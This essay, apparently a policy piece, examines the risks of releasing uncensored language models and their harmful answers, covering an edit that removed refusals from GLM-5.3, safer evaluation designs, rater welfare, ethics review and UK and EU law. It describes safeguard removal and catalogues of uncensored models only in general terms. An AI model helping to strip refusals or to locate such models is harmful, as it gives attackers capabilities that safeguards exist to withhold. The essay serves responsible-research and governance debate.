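The argument is much weaker for the first good uncensored version of a powerful new model. A company or a criminal group could easily afford an edit like the one Anthropic made to GLM-5.3, but that edit cost more than most curious individuals would spend, and the work takes some skill. Once someone shares the edited model for free, later users need neither the money nor the skill.

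The number of existing models is also a poor guide to their quality. Most of Young's edited versions, for example, still refused more than 5% of harmful requests. A careful evaluator would choose a version that rarely refuses, keeps its general ability and writes coherent answers on the dangerous subject, and an attacker would want the same one. The checks that make a model a trustworthy reference therefore make it riskier to release, and if the results are published, attackers can use them to choose which model to download.

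The argument also undermines the case for the release. If the new model is no better than existing ones, other researchers could use those instead. A better model would also be more useful to attackers. A release might still help other researchers repeat a study exactly, but they could do that with restricted access to the weights.

Even small increases in risk add up over successive releases. Anyone who argues that a new model adds little risk should compare it with the best uncensored model already available for the same subject, and say how much less money, skill and time an attacker would need with the new one.

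### Safer ways to get the same evidence

Many studies can avoid dangerous answers. For example, to test whether a jailbreak damages a model's reasoning, an evaluator can make the model refuse mathematics questions, as Nikolić and colleagues did, and then publish every question and answer.

A harmless stand-in task comes closer to the dangerous one. An evaluator interested in chemical weapons might ask for a long laboratory procedure for making a harmless chemical, which needs similar planning and precision. But the stand-in shouldn't match a dangerous procedure step by step, because a good answer may then teach much of what the evaluator meant to avoid.

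If a study needs harmful answers, its readers usually need only the results. The evaluator can publish the number of questions, the refusals on each subject, the average score and how often the judge agreed with experts, while keeping the answers and detailed rubrics private. Anthropic took roughly this approach with its edited GLM-5.3, as Wright describes. It reported refusal rates on three public sets of requests and included a screenshot of the model's reasoning about one request.

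Readers then have to trust answers they can't see. The evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the stored answers, a short string computed from them that would be different if anyone altered them. An approved reviewer could later read the answers and use the hash to confirm they are the originals.

Lin and colleagues planned to publish a catalogue of the uncensored models and a benchmark containing harmful answers from the ones they had tested. They argued that the benefits substantially outweighed a small added risk. A catalogue helps platforms find models to review, but it also helps people who want to use them. The researchers had already sent their findings privately to six platforms, two of which promised improvements, so much of the benefit did not depend on publishing the catalogue.

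Withholding harmful answers is harder in studies of judges, because other researchers need the text to test their own judges. The public release could contain only the refusals and harmless replies, and researchers could apply for access to the harmful answers.

Developers could also let outside researchers use their helpful-only models without handing over the weights. Anthropic has done this for some evaluators. The developer can check who the researchers are, record what they ask and withdraw access if something goes wrong. It can't do any of this after a public release. But the developer can also turn away critics, restrict what researchers publish or retire the model before anyone repeats the study. Weidmann's complaint about unequal access applies here too. A university or government institute could hold the model instead, run tests that researchers submit and return only the scores.

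The people who grade answers need protection as well. Reading violent or sexual material for hours can do lasting damage. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by content moderators in the United States who said their work had harmed their mental health. Evaluators should tell raters in advance what they will see, let them skip items or stop without losing pay, limit their hours and offer counselling. They should also leave out subjects the study doesn't need. Raters could learn something dangerous from instructions for a weapon, even though the text may not upset them, so those answers should go to specialists who already have the knowledge.

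### What ethics boards and conferences ask

The ethics board's decision on the cybercrime study is not evidence that publishing a catalogue of uncensored models, or their answers, is safe. The board classified the study as "Not Human Subjects Research". In US federal rules, that category depends mainly on whether researchers interact with living people or use identifiable private information about them. When boards assess research risks under these rules, they are also supposed to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Board review is more relevant to human raters, if the raters count as research subjects.

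Lin and colleagues also consulted the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computer-security research. Under the guide, researchers should consider everyone their work might affect, including people who never took part. This approach suits this kind of study much better, but researchers apply the guide themselves and have a stake in whether their own work goes ahead.

Conferences mostly require disclosure. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, includes questions about safeguards for any released model or dataset with a high risk of misuse, the instructions and pay given to human participants, and ethics approval. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, so the checklist does not forbid releasing an uncensored model.

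### What the law requires

Storing harmful answers can create legal problems even if the researcher never shares them. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. Academic research counts as a reasonable excuse under the Act, but a researcher would be wise to keep records of why the study needed the material and who could read it.

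As of September 2026, no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026). A voluntary federal scheme for checking new models before release did not cover open models.

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which broadly means whoever develops it and puts it on the market. Providers have had to document their models since August 2025, and the European Commission can now fine those who don't, as *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) explains. Someone who edits another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at an edit that uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original.

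Abliteration falls far below that threshold. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs at most 10^15 operations a second, the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on editing GLM-5.3 would buy at most about 8 × 10^21 operations. According to the law firm Freshfields, when nobody knows how much computing the original model needed, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Even the lower threshold is about four times what the edit could have used.

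But the amount of computing is only a rule of thumb. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals hardly affects the first two, but in a very capable model it might well increase systemic risk. A regulator could therefore decide that the editor is a provider even though the edit took little computing. Hacker and Holweg have proposed a clearer rule, though it is not law. As *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes it, the rule would count jailbreaking and related interventions as substantial modifications, along with extensive fine-tuning.

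These rules are unlikely to affect a researcher who edits a model and keeps it in the laboratory, because the researcher has put nothing on the market and the Act exempts models that people develop and use solely for scientific research. That exemption would be much harder to claim for a model on a public site, where anyone can download it for any purpose.
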